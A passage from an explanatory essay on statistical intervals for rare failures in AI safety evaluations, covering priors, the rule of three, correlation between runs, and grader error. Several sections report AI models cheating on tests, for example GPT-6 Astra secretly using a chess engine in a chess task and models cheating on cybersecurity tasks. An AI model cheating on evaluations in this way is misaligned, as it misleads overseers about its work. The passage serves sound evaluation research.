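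Suppose all 200 runs pass. Each item's failure rate then has a Beta(0.5, 10.5) posterior, with a mean of 0.5/11, or 4.5%. The average failure rate over the items has the same posterior mean, and its 95% interval is about 2.3% to 7.5%. The model therefore appears to fail at least 2.3% of the time, even though no run failed. The pooled Jeffreys interval for the same runs has an upper limit of about 1.2%.

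In general, with equal runs per item, the posterior mean is

(x + J/2) / (n + J)

Adding items doesn't lower the estimate, because the prior adds half a failure for each one. With ten runs per item and no failures, the posterior mean failure rate is 4.5% for 20 items or for 2,000. Only more runs per item reduce it, and with a single run per item it would be 25%. In patterns A and B, where 5% of runs fail, the posterior mean is 9.1%. The prior for one item is mild, but 20 independent copies of it produce a prior for the average failure rate that is concentrated near 50%.

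Bayesian papers on AI evaluation from 2025 differ on whether items should share a distribution. In Bowyer and colleagues' clustered model and in HiBayES, they do, so clean results on most items lower the estimates for all of them and the half failures don't accumulate. Hariri and colleagues, in *Don't Pass@k* (2025), instead give each question a separate uniform prior, so an item with ten clean runs has a posterior mean failure rate of 1/12, or 8.3%. They show that the resulting scores rank models in the same order as the plain average, but these priors would greatly inflate estimates of an absolute failure rate near zero.

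One could divide a single Jeffreys prior among the items, giving each a Beta(1/40, 1/40) prior. With no failures, the posterior mean falls to 0.25%, the same as for the pooled Jeffreys posterior. But this prior puts almost all its weight on items that always fail or never fail, so ten identical results leave the posterior with almost no uncertainty about an item's rate. In pattern B, the standard deviation of the average would be only about 0.3 percentage points.

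A shared distribution works better. For pattern C, the partially pooled estimates give the fixed-suite rate a standard deviation of 1.2 percentage points, somewhat below the pooled binomial figure of 1.5. But this calculation treats p and ρ as known, so in pattern B, where the estimate of ρ is 1, it would give a standard deviation of zero. A prior on ρ avoids the zero, but the width then depends on the prior. The pooled Wilson interval of 2.7% to 9.0% is wider than necessary for these 20 items, but it is the better choice for most reports on a fixed suite because it does not depend on ρ.

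## What no failures, or very few, can show

If none of 200 independent runs fails, an evaluator can report only an upper limit on the failure rate, and the choice of method affects that limit much more than it does after ten failures. The table gives the 95% upper limits for this case, in per cent.

| Method | Two-sided | One-sided |
|---|---|---|
| Wilson | 1.88 | 1.33 |
| Jeffreys | 1.25 | 0.95 |
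| Clopper–Pearson | 1.83 | 1.49 |
| Uniform prior | 1.82 | 1.48 |

The highest limit is about twice the lowest. Jeffreys gives the lowest limits because, with no observed failures, the half a failure in its prior is the only failure in the calculation. That half hardly matters when there are ten observed failures.

The one-sided Clopper–Pearson upper limit is about a fifth lower than the two-sided one after no failures, but only about 7% lower after ten. A one-sided limit suits a claim such as "this model fails less than 2% of the time", but the evaluator should choose it before the test. If the evaluator plans a two-sided interval and switches to a one-sided limit only when no run fails, coverage can drop to about 94%.

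Clopper–Pearson is the safest method for a result with no failures, because when failures are rare the ordinary Jeffreys upper limit falls below the true failure rate more often than it should. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals*, a paper on adverse effects in medicine, also recommends exact binomial limits when there are few or no events.

### The rule of three

With no failures, the Clopper–Pearson limit is easy to derive. A model with failure rate p passes n independent runs with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The one-sided 95% limit is the rate at which this probability is 5%:

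(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n · log(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, log(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

This is the *rule of three*, which James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand presented to doctors in 1983. For 200 runs it gives 1.5%. It is always slightly too high. Even for 20 patients, though, it gives 15%, compared with an exact value of 14% (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995, *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*). For the upper limit of a two-sided 95% interval, the 3 becomes 3.7.

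Eypasch and colleagues applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injury to a major blood vessel. The upper limit ranged from 0.4% to 12% of operations. They thought it premature, or even irresponsible, to call such an operation the method of choice based on one series.

The rule can also help plan the size of a test. *CORE-RL* (2026), which evaluates control policies trained by reinforcement learning, calculates that about 45 episodes without a failure are enough to show a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence. At 95% confidence, the number rises to 59, or to 72 if the upper limit comes from a two-sided interval. A report that claims a rate "below 5%" therefore needs to state the confidence level and whether the interval is one-sided or two-sided.

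### Twenty items with ten clean runs each

If the 200 clean runs come from 20 items with ten runs each, the 1.5% limit still holds for the fixed suite, because differences between items can only make a clean result less likely than the binomial formula implies.

For new items, the limit depends on ρ, which the usual formula cannot estimate when no run fails. The likelihood cannot determine ρ either, because if the true failure rate is zero, every run passes whatever ρ is, and all values of ρ fit the data equally well. The evaluator has to assume a value or take one from another evaluation.

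Given a value of ρ, the beta-binomial model supplies the limit. At first, an item's next run fails with probability p. Each clean run makes it more likely that the item is a safe one, and after k clean runs the chance that the next one fails is

p · hₖ, where hₖ = (1 − ρ) / (1 − ρ + kρ)

The chance that all m runs of an item pass is the product of (1 − p·hₖ) for k from 0 to m − 1. For J items, the chance that every run passes is this product raised to the power J, and the one-sided 95% limit is the p that makes that chance 5%. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) obtains the same probability for one item by averaging (1 − θ)ᵐ over a Beta distribution of item rates θ, which gives B(a, b + m)/B(a, b) in the notation used earlier.

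The factor hₖ is roughly the fraction of a trial that an extra clean run counts for. When ρ = 0, every hₖ is 1 and all 200 runs count in full. When ρ = 0.5, hₖ is 1/(k + 1), so an item's second clean run counts as half a trial, its third as a third, and so on. Each item's ten runs then count as 2.93 trials, and all 20 items together count as 58.6. The rule of three gives a limit of 3/58.6, or 5.1%, and the exact limit is 5.0%. When ρ = 1, only the first run of each item counts, and the limit is 13.9%, the same as for 20 independent runs.

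This short function finds the limit:

```python
from math import log
from scipy.optimize import brentq

def clean_limit(J, m, rho, level=0.95):
    h = [1.0] + [(1 - rho) / (1 - rho + k * rho) for k in range(1, m)]
    def gap(p):
        return J * sum(log(1 - p * hk) for hk in h) - log(1 - level)
    return brentq(gap, 0, 1 - 1e-12)

for rho in [0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 1]:
    print(rho, clean_limit(20, 10, rho))
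```

### A table instead of one limit

Nobody can estimate ρ from a result with no failures, so the evaluator should report limits for several values of ρ. The table gives one-sided 95% upper limits on the failure rate for new items, in per cent, for 20 items with ten runs each.

| ρ | No failures | No failures, worst case | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 3.1 |
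| 0.1 | 2.1 | 2.3 | 3.1 | 4.0 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 3.4 | 3.9 | 4.8 |
| 0.5 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 6.4 | 7.5 |
| 0.8 | 8.9 | 11.4 | 10.2 | 11.1 |
| 1 | 13.9 | 13.9 | – | – |

The table has a "worst case" column because the chance of a clean result depends on the shape of the distribution of item rates as well as on ρ. The other columns assume a Beta distribution. *Markov counting models for correlated binary responses* (2013) describes an alternative, the q-power family, which would lower the limit at ρ = 0.5 from 5.0% to 3.9%. The limit is highest if some items never fail and the rest all fail at one common rate, because no other distribution with the same average and ρ makes a clean result more likely. At ρ = 0.5, this highest limit is 7.5%. A Clopper–Pearson limit from the effective sample size of 36 would be 7.9%, so that shortcut is cautious here.

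A borrowed ρ should come from a similar evaluation. Zhou and colleagues report a median ρ of 0.744 for coding problems, which would give a limit of about 8%, though their interval widths imply a slightly higher ρ. But a safety suite may not mix easy and hopeless items as coding benchmarks do. The refusal results for Llama 3.1 8B are closer in subject, and their ρ of about 0.65 gives a limit of 6.7%. However, that model failed to refuse in 17% of runs, and ρ could be quite different for a model that hardly ever fails.

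The most cautious choice is ρ = 1, which means counting items instead of runs. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) does this for some results where only the overall rate is still available, not the judgement of each answer, and calculates the Wilson interval from 52 prompts rather than 670 generated answers. With no failures, that choice would raise the two-sided upper limit from 0.6% to 6.9%.

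Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, tested whether a coding benchmark's offline grading option would reject correct solutions because it blocks downloads. The option rejected none of the 59 solutions it could affect, which came from 25 tasks. If all the solutions are independent, the one-sided upper limit on the rejection rate is 4.95%. At the other extreme, where only the tasks are independent, the upper limit on the share of tasks with a rejection is 11.29%. Neither limit rules out the 3% rate that the study set out to test. Ruling it out would have taken 99 independent solutions without a rejection.

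Ding and colleagues also excluded 222 other solutions from these limits because the option did not affect how they were graded. Counting all 281 solutions would have lowered the first limit to 1.1%, even though the extra ones could not have revealed the problem. A safety suite can also include trials that cannot reveal a failure, for example if an agent crashes before it has a chance to cheat.

### More runs or more items after a clean result

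An evaluator who finds the limit too high can rerun the same items or write new ones. At ρ = 0.5, going from ten to a hundred runs on each of the 20 items lowers the limit for new items from 5.0% to 2.9%. Doubling the number of items to 40, with ten runs each, lowers it to 2.5% with a fifth as many runs in total. The general reason, given in *When More Sampling Hurts*, is that the chance of seeing no event in repeated runs of one item falls only as a power of the number of runs, whereas for independent trials it falls exponentially.

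Extra runs can still reveal failures that a shallow test misses. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) repeated fixed prompts and found failures in every model it tested. The estimated failure rates were near zero with few samples per prompt and settled only after a moderate number. The pooled rate is unbiased for any number of runs, so the paper's conclusion that shallow testing systematically underestimates the risk is too strong as a statement about averages. But when failures are rare, most small tests produce none and a few produce too many, so a typical small test gives a rate that is too low.

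### One or two failures

A single failure raises the limit from 1.5% to 2.3% at ρ = 0, and from 5.0% to 6.4% at ρ = 0.5. Uncertainty about ρ still affects the limit much more than the failure does.

The first failure does give some information about ρ, because an item that fails once and passes nine times rules out ρ = 1 and makes very high values less plausible. When failures are rare, an item with at least one failure in ten runs has exactly one about 57% of the time if ρ is 0.2, 34% if it is 0.5 and 17% if it is 0.8. The standard estimate of ρ from one failure is exactly zero, but this is weak evidence that ρ is low, because there is no second failure that could have fallen on the same item. The estimate is 0.11 from two failures on the same item and slightly below zero from two on different items. The evaluator should therefore keep the whole table and not switch to an estimated ρ as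 soon as one exists.

Failures matter more when there is a fixed threshold, because each one raises the number of runs needed to show that the failure rate is below it. Showing that the rate is below 5% with one-sided 95% confidence takes 59 independent runs if none fail, 93 if one fails, or 124 if two fail. For a 1% threshold, the numbers are 299, 473 and 628.

*CORE-RL* suggests extending a test only while certification still looks feasible. That saves runs but gives the model extra chances to pass. If the true failure rate is exactly 5%, the chance of passing 59 runs without a failure is 4.8%. If the evaluator responds to a single failure by adding 34 runs and accepts one failure in 93, the total chance of passing rises to 7.5%. The evaluator should either fix the number of runs in advance or use limits designed for repeated looks at the data.

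### Earlier evidence and combined limits

When a test finds no failures, the prior has a large effect on a Bayesian limit. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, argue that standard priors are usually not sensible in this case. Their example, from Hanley and Lippman-Hand, is a new contrast agent for X-rays that caused no serious reaction in 167 patients. A uniform prior gives a 95% upper limit of 1.8%, and the Jeffreys prior gives 1.1%. Both priors treat a reaction rate above 50% as being as likely as one below it, although the old agent's rate was 0.15%.

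Winkler and colleagues instead used a prior with a mean of 0.15% and a 95% chance that the rate was below 0.75%. After the 167 patients, the upper limit was 0.11%. Nearly all of that precision came from the prior, whose upper limit was below the 1.8% given by the rule of three. A developer could justify a similar prior from tests of an earlier model, but a sceptical reader may doubt that the new model resembles the old one. The developer should therefore also report the limit calculated without the prior.

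They also show that a high limit is not always the cautious choice. The newborn daughter of one of them tested positive for a metabolic disorder, in a screening programme that had given about 13,000 correct negatives and no false positives. Using the rule of three's limit as the false-positive rate gave a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder, while using the lower average of their posterior distribution gave 5.3%. Similarly, if a monitor for cheating has never raised a false alarm, using the upper limit of its false-alarm rate makes a real alarm easier to dismiss.

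*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that the rule becomes even more conservative when people combine several limits. With 200 independent clean runs for each of five kinds of harm, adding the five limits gives 7.5% for the sum of the rates. But if the rates added up to 1.5%, all 1,000 runs would pass at most about 5% of the time, so the correct limit is only 1.5%.

### How much a clean result can prove

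Kaur calculates the probability that a model with a given failure rate would pass every prompt in a test, and calls this the false-certification probability. A model that fails one prompt in 1,000 would show no failures on 520 independent prompts, the size of AdvBench, 59.4% of the time. A model that fails one prompt in 100 would do so 0.5% of the time. This differs from the probability that a model with a clean result is unsafe, which would also depend on how common unsafe models are.

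The next table shows how many independent prompts a model must pass without a failure to support different claims. The second row is the rule of three in reverse. The other rows compare two possibilities, that the model fails at the stated rate and that it fails half as often, and give the number of prompts needed to cut the odds of the higher rate by a given factor.

| Claim | Rate of 1% | Rate of 0.1% | Rate of 0.01% |
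|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of the higher rate fall by half | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| A model at this rate would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| Odds fall tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| Odds fall a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

The required factor depends on how much worse one error is than the other. If releasing an unsafe model is a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the two possibilities start out equally likely, Kaur's rule requires a hundredfold reduction. That is feasible for a failure rate of 1%, but at 0.01% it takes more than 90,000 prompts. Kaur concludes that for very rare harms, developers should rely on other kinds of evidence instead of building larger benchmarks.

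Kaur also compares a clean result with a single failure, again as evidence for a given failure rate against half that rate. With 520 prompts, the two are equally strong evidence, in opposite directions, when the given rate is about 0.13%, or 0.7 expected failures. One failure is stronger evidence below that rate, and a clean result is stronger above it. At 0.1%, one failure multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 1.54, while a clean result divides them by 1.3. At 0.2%, one failure multiplies the odds by only 1.2, while a clean result divides them by 1.7.

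Kaur reports that at a rate of 1%, a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as one failure. Both results favour the lower rate, because a model that fails 1% of the time should fail about five of 520 prompts. The comparison applies only to claims about rates. If a developer claims that a model cannot produce some dangerous output at all, one reproducible failure refutes the claim, and no number of clean runs can prove it.

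These figures depend on assumed failure rates, and Kaur acknowledges that published estimates for leading models are sparse. They also depend on the prompts being nearly independent. If the prompts come in families of ten with a correlation of 0.1, the chance of seeing no failures at a true failure rate of 0.1% rises from 59% to about 70% under a beta-binomial model. At a failure rate of 1%, the number of prompts needed rises from 299 to 430.

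Every rate here is also a rate of *detected* failures. If the scoring method catches only half of all failures, an upper limit of 1.5% on detected failures implies a limit of about 3% on actual ones. Kaur recommends measuring detection with a positive control, a model known to have the dangerous capability. When testers adapt each prompt to the last answer, the whole campaign is one trial, so a hundred unsuccessful prompts from one expert count as a single trial with no failure. That trial can still be strong evidence. If such a campaign would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones, one unsuccessful campaign divides the odds that the model is dangerous by nine. These percentages are illustrative, and a developer would have to measure them before giving an unsuccessful campaign that much weight.

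## What published safety evaluations report and leave out

A reader needs the number of failures on each item to calculate most of the intervals described so far. Published safety evaluations often give only a rate, and sometimes don't make clear what it measures.

### Gray Swan's cheating benchmark

Gray Swan's December 2026 cheating benchmark covers 20 models and 25 scenarios. Average cheating rates across the scenarios ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Faisal says Astra cheated in 0.8% of scenarios, but one scenario in 25 is 4%, so 0.8% cannot be a share of scenarios.

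Faisal reports that the scenarios come from 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times. If every scenario had one variant, each model would have 125 runs and its rate would be a multiple of 0.8%. Astra's 0.8% and the 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon are multiples of 0.8%, but the 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 isn't, so some scenarios probably have several variants and the total is probably larger than 125. The tracker's front page doesn't give run totals, but Faisal says the firm publishes its full data for each model and environment, so a reader can replace the assumed 125 with the real number.

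The table gives 95% Wilson intervals under two extreme assumptions, in per cent.

| Model | Cheating rate | 125 independent runs | 25 independent scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8 | 0.1 to 4.4 | 0.0 to 14.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1 | 1.8 to 9.2 | 0.7 to 19.7 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0 | 4.4 to 14.1 | 2.2 to 25.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8 | 54.1 to 70.8 | 43.4 to 78.8 |

The last column assumes an intraclass correlation of 1, so each scenario counts as a single trial.

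For Astra, the last column is too pessimistic. Astra's average cheating rate of 0.8% over 25 scenarios means the scenarios' rates add up to about 20%, so Astra can't have cheated in more than about a fifth of any scenario's runs. Even if all the cheating happened in one scenario, the standard error across scenarios would be 0.8 percentage points, about the same as for 125 independent runs. However, 25 scenarios with almost no cheating are weak evidence about how often a new scenario would make Astra cheat every time.

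For Opus 5.5, Faisal gives an interval of 1.2% to 7.8% but not the method used to calculate it. A Wilson interval from about 150 independent runs would be equally wide but higher, at 1.9% to 8.5%. The published interval looks more like the result of resampling. Resampling about 140 individual runs would give about this width, and so would resampling whole scenarios if the cheating was spread over five scenarios at about 20% each. If Gray Swan ran several hundred runs, the interval must already allow for some correlation between them, because a pooled interval from 500 runs would be about half as wide.

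The gap between Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash holds under either assumption. The gap between Opus 5.5 and Neon is harder to judge because their intervals overlap in both columns. Since all the models ran the same scenarios, the best comparison is an interval around the average per-scenario difference between the two models. Arawjo prefers paired comparisons like this because they cancel the noise that both models share. Scenarios from the same environment may also resemble each other, in which case the effective sample size is closer to the 11 environments than to the 25 scenarios.

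Choosing the wrong unit of analysis can make even a huge dataset look more precise than it is. Gray Swan reports 157,308 successes in 5.7 million attempts in its public attack contest, a rate of 2.8%. A binomial margin of error for that rate would be less than 0.02 percentage points. But the attempts came from 4,508 people, only 1,179 of whom succeeded. With about 1,260 attempts per person, a correlation of just 0.01 between attempts by the same person would make the margin nearly four times as wide.

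### Prompts, passes and flags

The 2023 model card for Anthropic's Claude 2 reports four harmful prompts but not how many of their 20 responses were harmful. Kaur points out that, according to the card, one of the four attacks worked in about half of its five responses. If that means two or three, the total was between 5 and 18 harmful responses, or 0.3% to 1.1% of all 1,640. Without the other three counts, the intraclass correlation could still be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9, and the design effect from 1.4 to 4.7.

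Evaluators' reports from 2026 have similar problems. Kouremetis found that 37.1% of passes on a set of cybersecurity tasks involved cheating, and compared this with two earlier audits. One, by NIST, had found cheating in 0.3% of logs, and the other had found it in 3.4% of successful runs. The 37.1% is comparable only with the 3.4%, and is about 11 times as high. Passes that involved cheating make up 15.4% of all runs, which is about 50 times NIST's figure. Both comparisons support Kouremetis's conclusion that cheating was much more common than the audits suggested, but a reader who compared 37.1% with 0.3% would overstate the increase.

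Kouremetis also reports that four of the 22 models cheated more when the prompt told them not to. With only 23 runs per model and prompt, one or two extra cases of cheating are enough to produce such an increase. If a model cheated in 10% of independent runs under both prompts, there would be about a 40% chance of seeing more cheating under the prompt that forbids it. The drop in the overall cheating rate, from 33.0% to 8.5%, is based on about 500 runs per prompt and is much harder to attribute to chance.

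A count of models that cheated at least once depends heavily on the number of runs. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports on AISI's tests of five models on cybersecurity tasks. A model that cheats in 1% of independent runs has an 87% chance of cheating at least once in 200 runs, but only a 21% chance in 23 runs. AISI also reports the percentage of runs with cheating, which is more informative than the count.

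Reports can also count flags from a monitoring system. In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI compares the model with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour. The precision of that ratio depends on the number of flags, not the number of tasks. If the counts were 10 and 20 and the flags were independent, a 95% interval for the ratio would run from 0.23 to 1.07, so the two models might not differ. With 100 and 200 flags, it would run from 0.39 to 0.64.

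Small samples can still provide convincing evidence for a narrow claim. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated a test in which GPT-6 Astra had to use its own ability to play chess against a strong program. Astra secretly used a chess engine in all 20 runs. Hoang then added a file defining "your own ability" as the model's own knowledge and reasoning, and Astra used the engine in none of five runs. The Wilson interval for the second result still extends to 43%, but if the definition made no difference, the chance of a split this complete would be 1 in 53,130. The definition therefore almost certainly changed Astra's behaviour in this scenario. The result also shows that the failure count can depend on how the evaluator words the rule. Because the test covers only one scenario, it provides no estimate of how often Astra cheats elsewhere.

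### What disclosures and guidance cover

Kaur's preliminary review covered nine public reports on leading models, published by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta between 2023 and May 2025. Only one result in these reports had both an exact numerator and an exact denominator for a yes-or-no harm rate. None of the reports gave the information about dependence between runs that a reader would need to interpret such a rate. The review ends in May 2025, and practice may have improved since then. The problem also extends beyond safety evaluations. Arawjo notes that only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers reported any statistics.

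Developers often want to show that a new model is safer than the last one, which takes more data than bounding one model's failure rate. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that "safer than its predecessor" means the model scored better on a set of evaluations someone built. Kaur calculated that with 520 independent prompts per model, the size of AdvBench, a one-sided test at the 5% level would detect a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5% 22.6% of the time. Raising that to 80% would take about 3,679 prompts per model. A report that finds no significant difference between two models should therefore state how large a difference the test could have detected.

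NIST, in its draft AI 800-2, and the Canadian AI Safety Institute have begun to address these gaps by proposing that evaluators quantify uncertainty with confidence intervals and mitigate errors by AI graders. Arawjo supports these proposals but objects that such guidelines often don't name a method, and that the ones that do tend to assume large benchmarks. An evaluator with 20 items could follow such guidelines and still publish a Wald or bootstrap interval that is much too narrow.

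### Errors by the grader

Binomial intervals, including Wilson and Jeffreys, take every pass or failure verdict as correct. In practice the grader is often another language model, which makes mistakes in both directions. If the true failure rate is p, the grader catches a share s of failures and it wrongly flags a share f of passes, the expected rate of flagged runs is

q = s·p + f·(1 − p)

Suppose a model fails 1% of the time, and the grader flags every failure but also 2% of passes. The expected measured failure rate is 1% + 0.99 × 2%, or 2.98%, and about two-thirds of the flags are false. More runs narrow the interval around 2.98% rather than the true 1%. With 200 independent runs, the Wilson interval contains the true rate about 29% of the time, and with 2,000 it almost never does.

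Grading errors can also make two equally safe models appear different. Arawjo notes that AI graders tend to favour answers that are longer, more confident or from the same model as the grader. Suppose two models both fail 1% of the time, but the grader wrongly flags 2% of one model's passes and 1% of the other's. The expected measured failure rates are then 3.0% and 2.0%. With 5,000 independent runs of each model, that gap is more than three standard errors, so the difference would usually be statistically significant even though the models are equally safe.

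High agreement between the grader and human reviewers doesn't rule this out. In the example with a 2% false-flag rate, the grader agrees with a perfect human reviewer on 98% of runs, yet the reported failure rate is three times the true rate. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance, is only about 0.49, because nearly all runs pass, so two graders would agree on most of them by chance. Arawjo found that the risk of false positives remains even when evaluators use kappa. For many agreement measures on numerical scores, the risk was highest when agreement was "almost perfect".

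One remedy is to have people check every flagged run. After a language model searched the logs, CAISI did this for the cases of successful cheating it reported. This removes false alarms but can't find failures that the grader missed, so the result is a lower bound on the true rate. To estimate the missed failures, people also have to read some runs that the grader passed.

### Correcting the rate with human labels

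Arawjo recommends *prediction-powered inference*, a method that estimates the grader's bias from a random subset of runs that people have labelled. In its simplest form, the corrected rate is

AI-flagged share of the other runs + average of (human verdict − AI verdict) on the labelled runs

where a failure counts as 1 and a pass as 0. If the AI flags 3% of the unlabelled runs and, on the labelled ones, its rate is two percentage points above the human rate, the corrected rate is 1%.

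The correction has its own sampling error, which can be larger than that of the original rate. Suppose the AI has the same error rates as before and grades 2,200 independent runs, and people also label a random 200 of them. The uncorrected rate has a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points. The corrected rate has a standard error of 1.1 points, mostly because the estimate of the bias comes from only 200 runs. The 200 human labels alone would give a standard error of only 0.7 points, so the simple correction removes the bias but is less precise than using no AI grader.

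A weighted version avoids this:

human failure rate on the labelled runs + λ × (AI rate on the other runs − AI rate on the labelled runs)

With λ = 1 this is the simple correction, and with λ = 0 it ignores the AI. Here the best value is about 0.3, which reduces the standard error to 0.6 points. Arawjo's software estimates λ from the data and pulls it towards a more stable value, because a small labelled set gives an unreliable estimate.

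At best, having the AI grade 2,000 extra runs improves the estimate only slightly. Arawjo's rule of thumb is that a grader is worthwhile if its squared correlation with human scores is at least 0.4 and too poor to use if that figure is below 0.2. In this example the figure is 0.33, even though the grader is right 98% of the time. When failures are rare, false alarms easily outnumber real failures, so a grader for a safety suite needs a very low false-alarm rate.

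Arawjo's software requires at least 15 human labels before it calculates a correction. At a failure rate of 1%, a random sample of 15 runs would contain no failures 86% of the time, and a sample of 200 would contain none 13% of the time. The minimum was not designed for rare failures. A normal approximation based on one or two labelled failures is unreliable for the same reasons as the Wald interval.

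Evaluators can use labels more efficiently by choosing runs according to the AI grader's verdict. Of the 2,200 runs in the example, the grader would flag about 66. People could check all of these and use the remaining 134 labels on a random sample of the runs it passed. False alarms would then add no error. But even if those 134 runs contained no missed failures, the one-sided 95% upper limit on missed failures would be 2.2% of the runs the grader passed, more than twice the model's true failure rate. Lowering that limit to 0.5% would take about 600 labels. Testing the grader on transcripts with known failures can give better evidence of what it misses, if those failures resemble the ones the model would produce.

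### Asking the same grader again

Running the grader several times on each transcript and taking a majority vote is cheaper than human labelling, but it corrects only mistakes that vary between ratings. If the grader misapplies a rule or misses something deep in a long log, it will probably make the same mistake each time. Suppose the grader wrongly flags 1% of passing transcripts every time, and has a 1% chance of wrongly flagging each of the others on any given rating. A single rating gives a false-flag rate of about 2%. A majority vote over five ratings removes nearly all the random errors but leaves a false-flag rate of 1%, so a model with a true failure rate of 1% would still appear to fail about 2% of the time.

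The design effect applies to ratings as well as runs. In the study of repeated ratings mentioned earlier, ten ratings were worth fewer than two independent ones, which implies that their correlation was above 0.44. Each transcript should therefore count once, however often the grader rates it.

Using several models as graders helps to the extent that they make different mistakes. In one of Arawjo's demonstrations, the researchers combined several graders, kept a separate validation set and had two people score a random subset. The graders reached "substantial agreement" with the human raters, but analyzing the graders' uncorrected scores still produced a false finding that looked highly significant. Two graders that share a bias will agree with each other, so evaluators should test them against human labels.

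### What a report should state

Kaur's template for reporting a test without failures has 22 fields, including the trial unit, the intraclass correlation and the claim the result supports. Kaur considers it largely a matter of reporting data that developers already have. That is true of the counts, but probably not of some other fields, such as how often the test would detect a harmful capability in a model known to have it. For an ordinary pass rate on a small suite, a report should state at least:

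- what counts as a failure, and whether the rate is a share of runs, items, passes or something else;
- the number of items, the number of runs of each item, and how many runs the evaluator excluded and why;
- the number of failures on each item, and which items share a template, environment or test set;
- whether the claim is about these items or about others like them, and how the evaluator chose the items;
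- the weights, if the total combines several test sets;
- the interval method, the confidence level, whether the limits are one-sided or two-sided, and whether the evaluator chose them before seeing the results;
- the estimated intraclass correlation or, if there are too few failures to estimate it, the limits for several assumed values;
- who or what graded the runs, how many runs people checked and how they chose them, and the number of errors in each direction.

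The number of failures on each item is the most useful of these, because readers can use it to calculate a pooled or clustered interval themselves. Evaluators can publish a table of failures and runs for "item 1" to "item 25" without revealing anything about the prompts, which they often have good reason to keep secret. Gray Swan, for example, does so to keep them out of training data.
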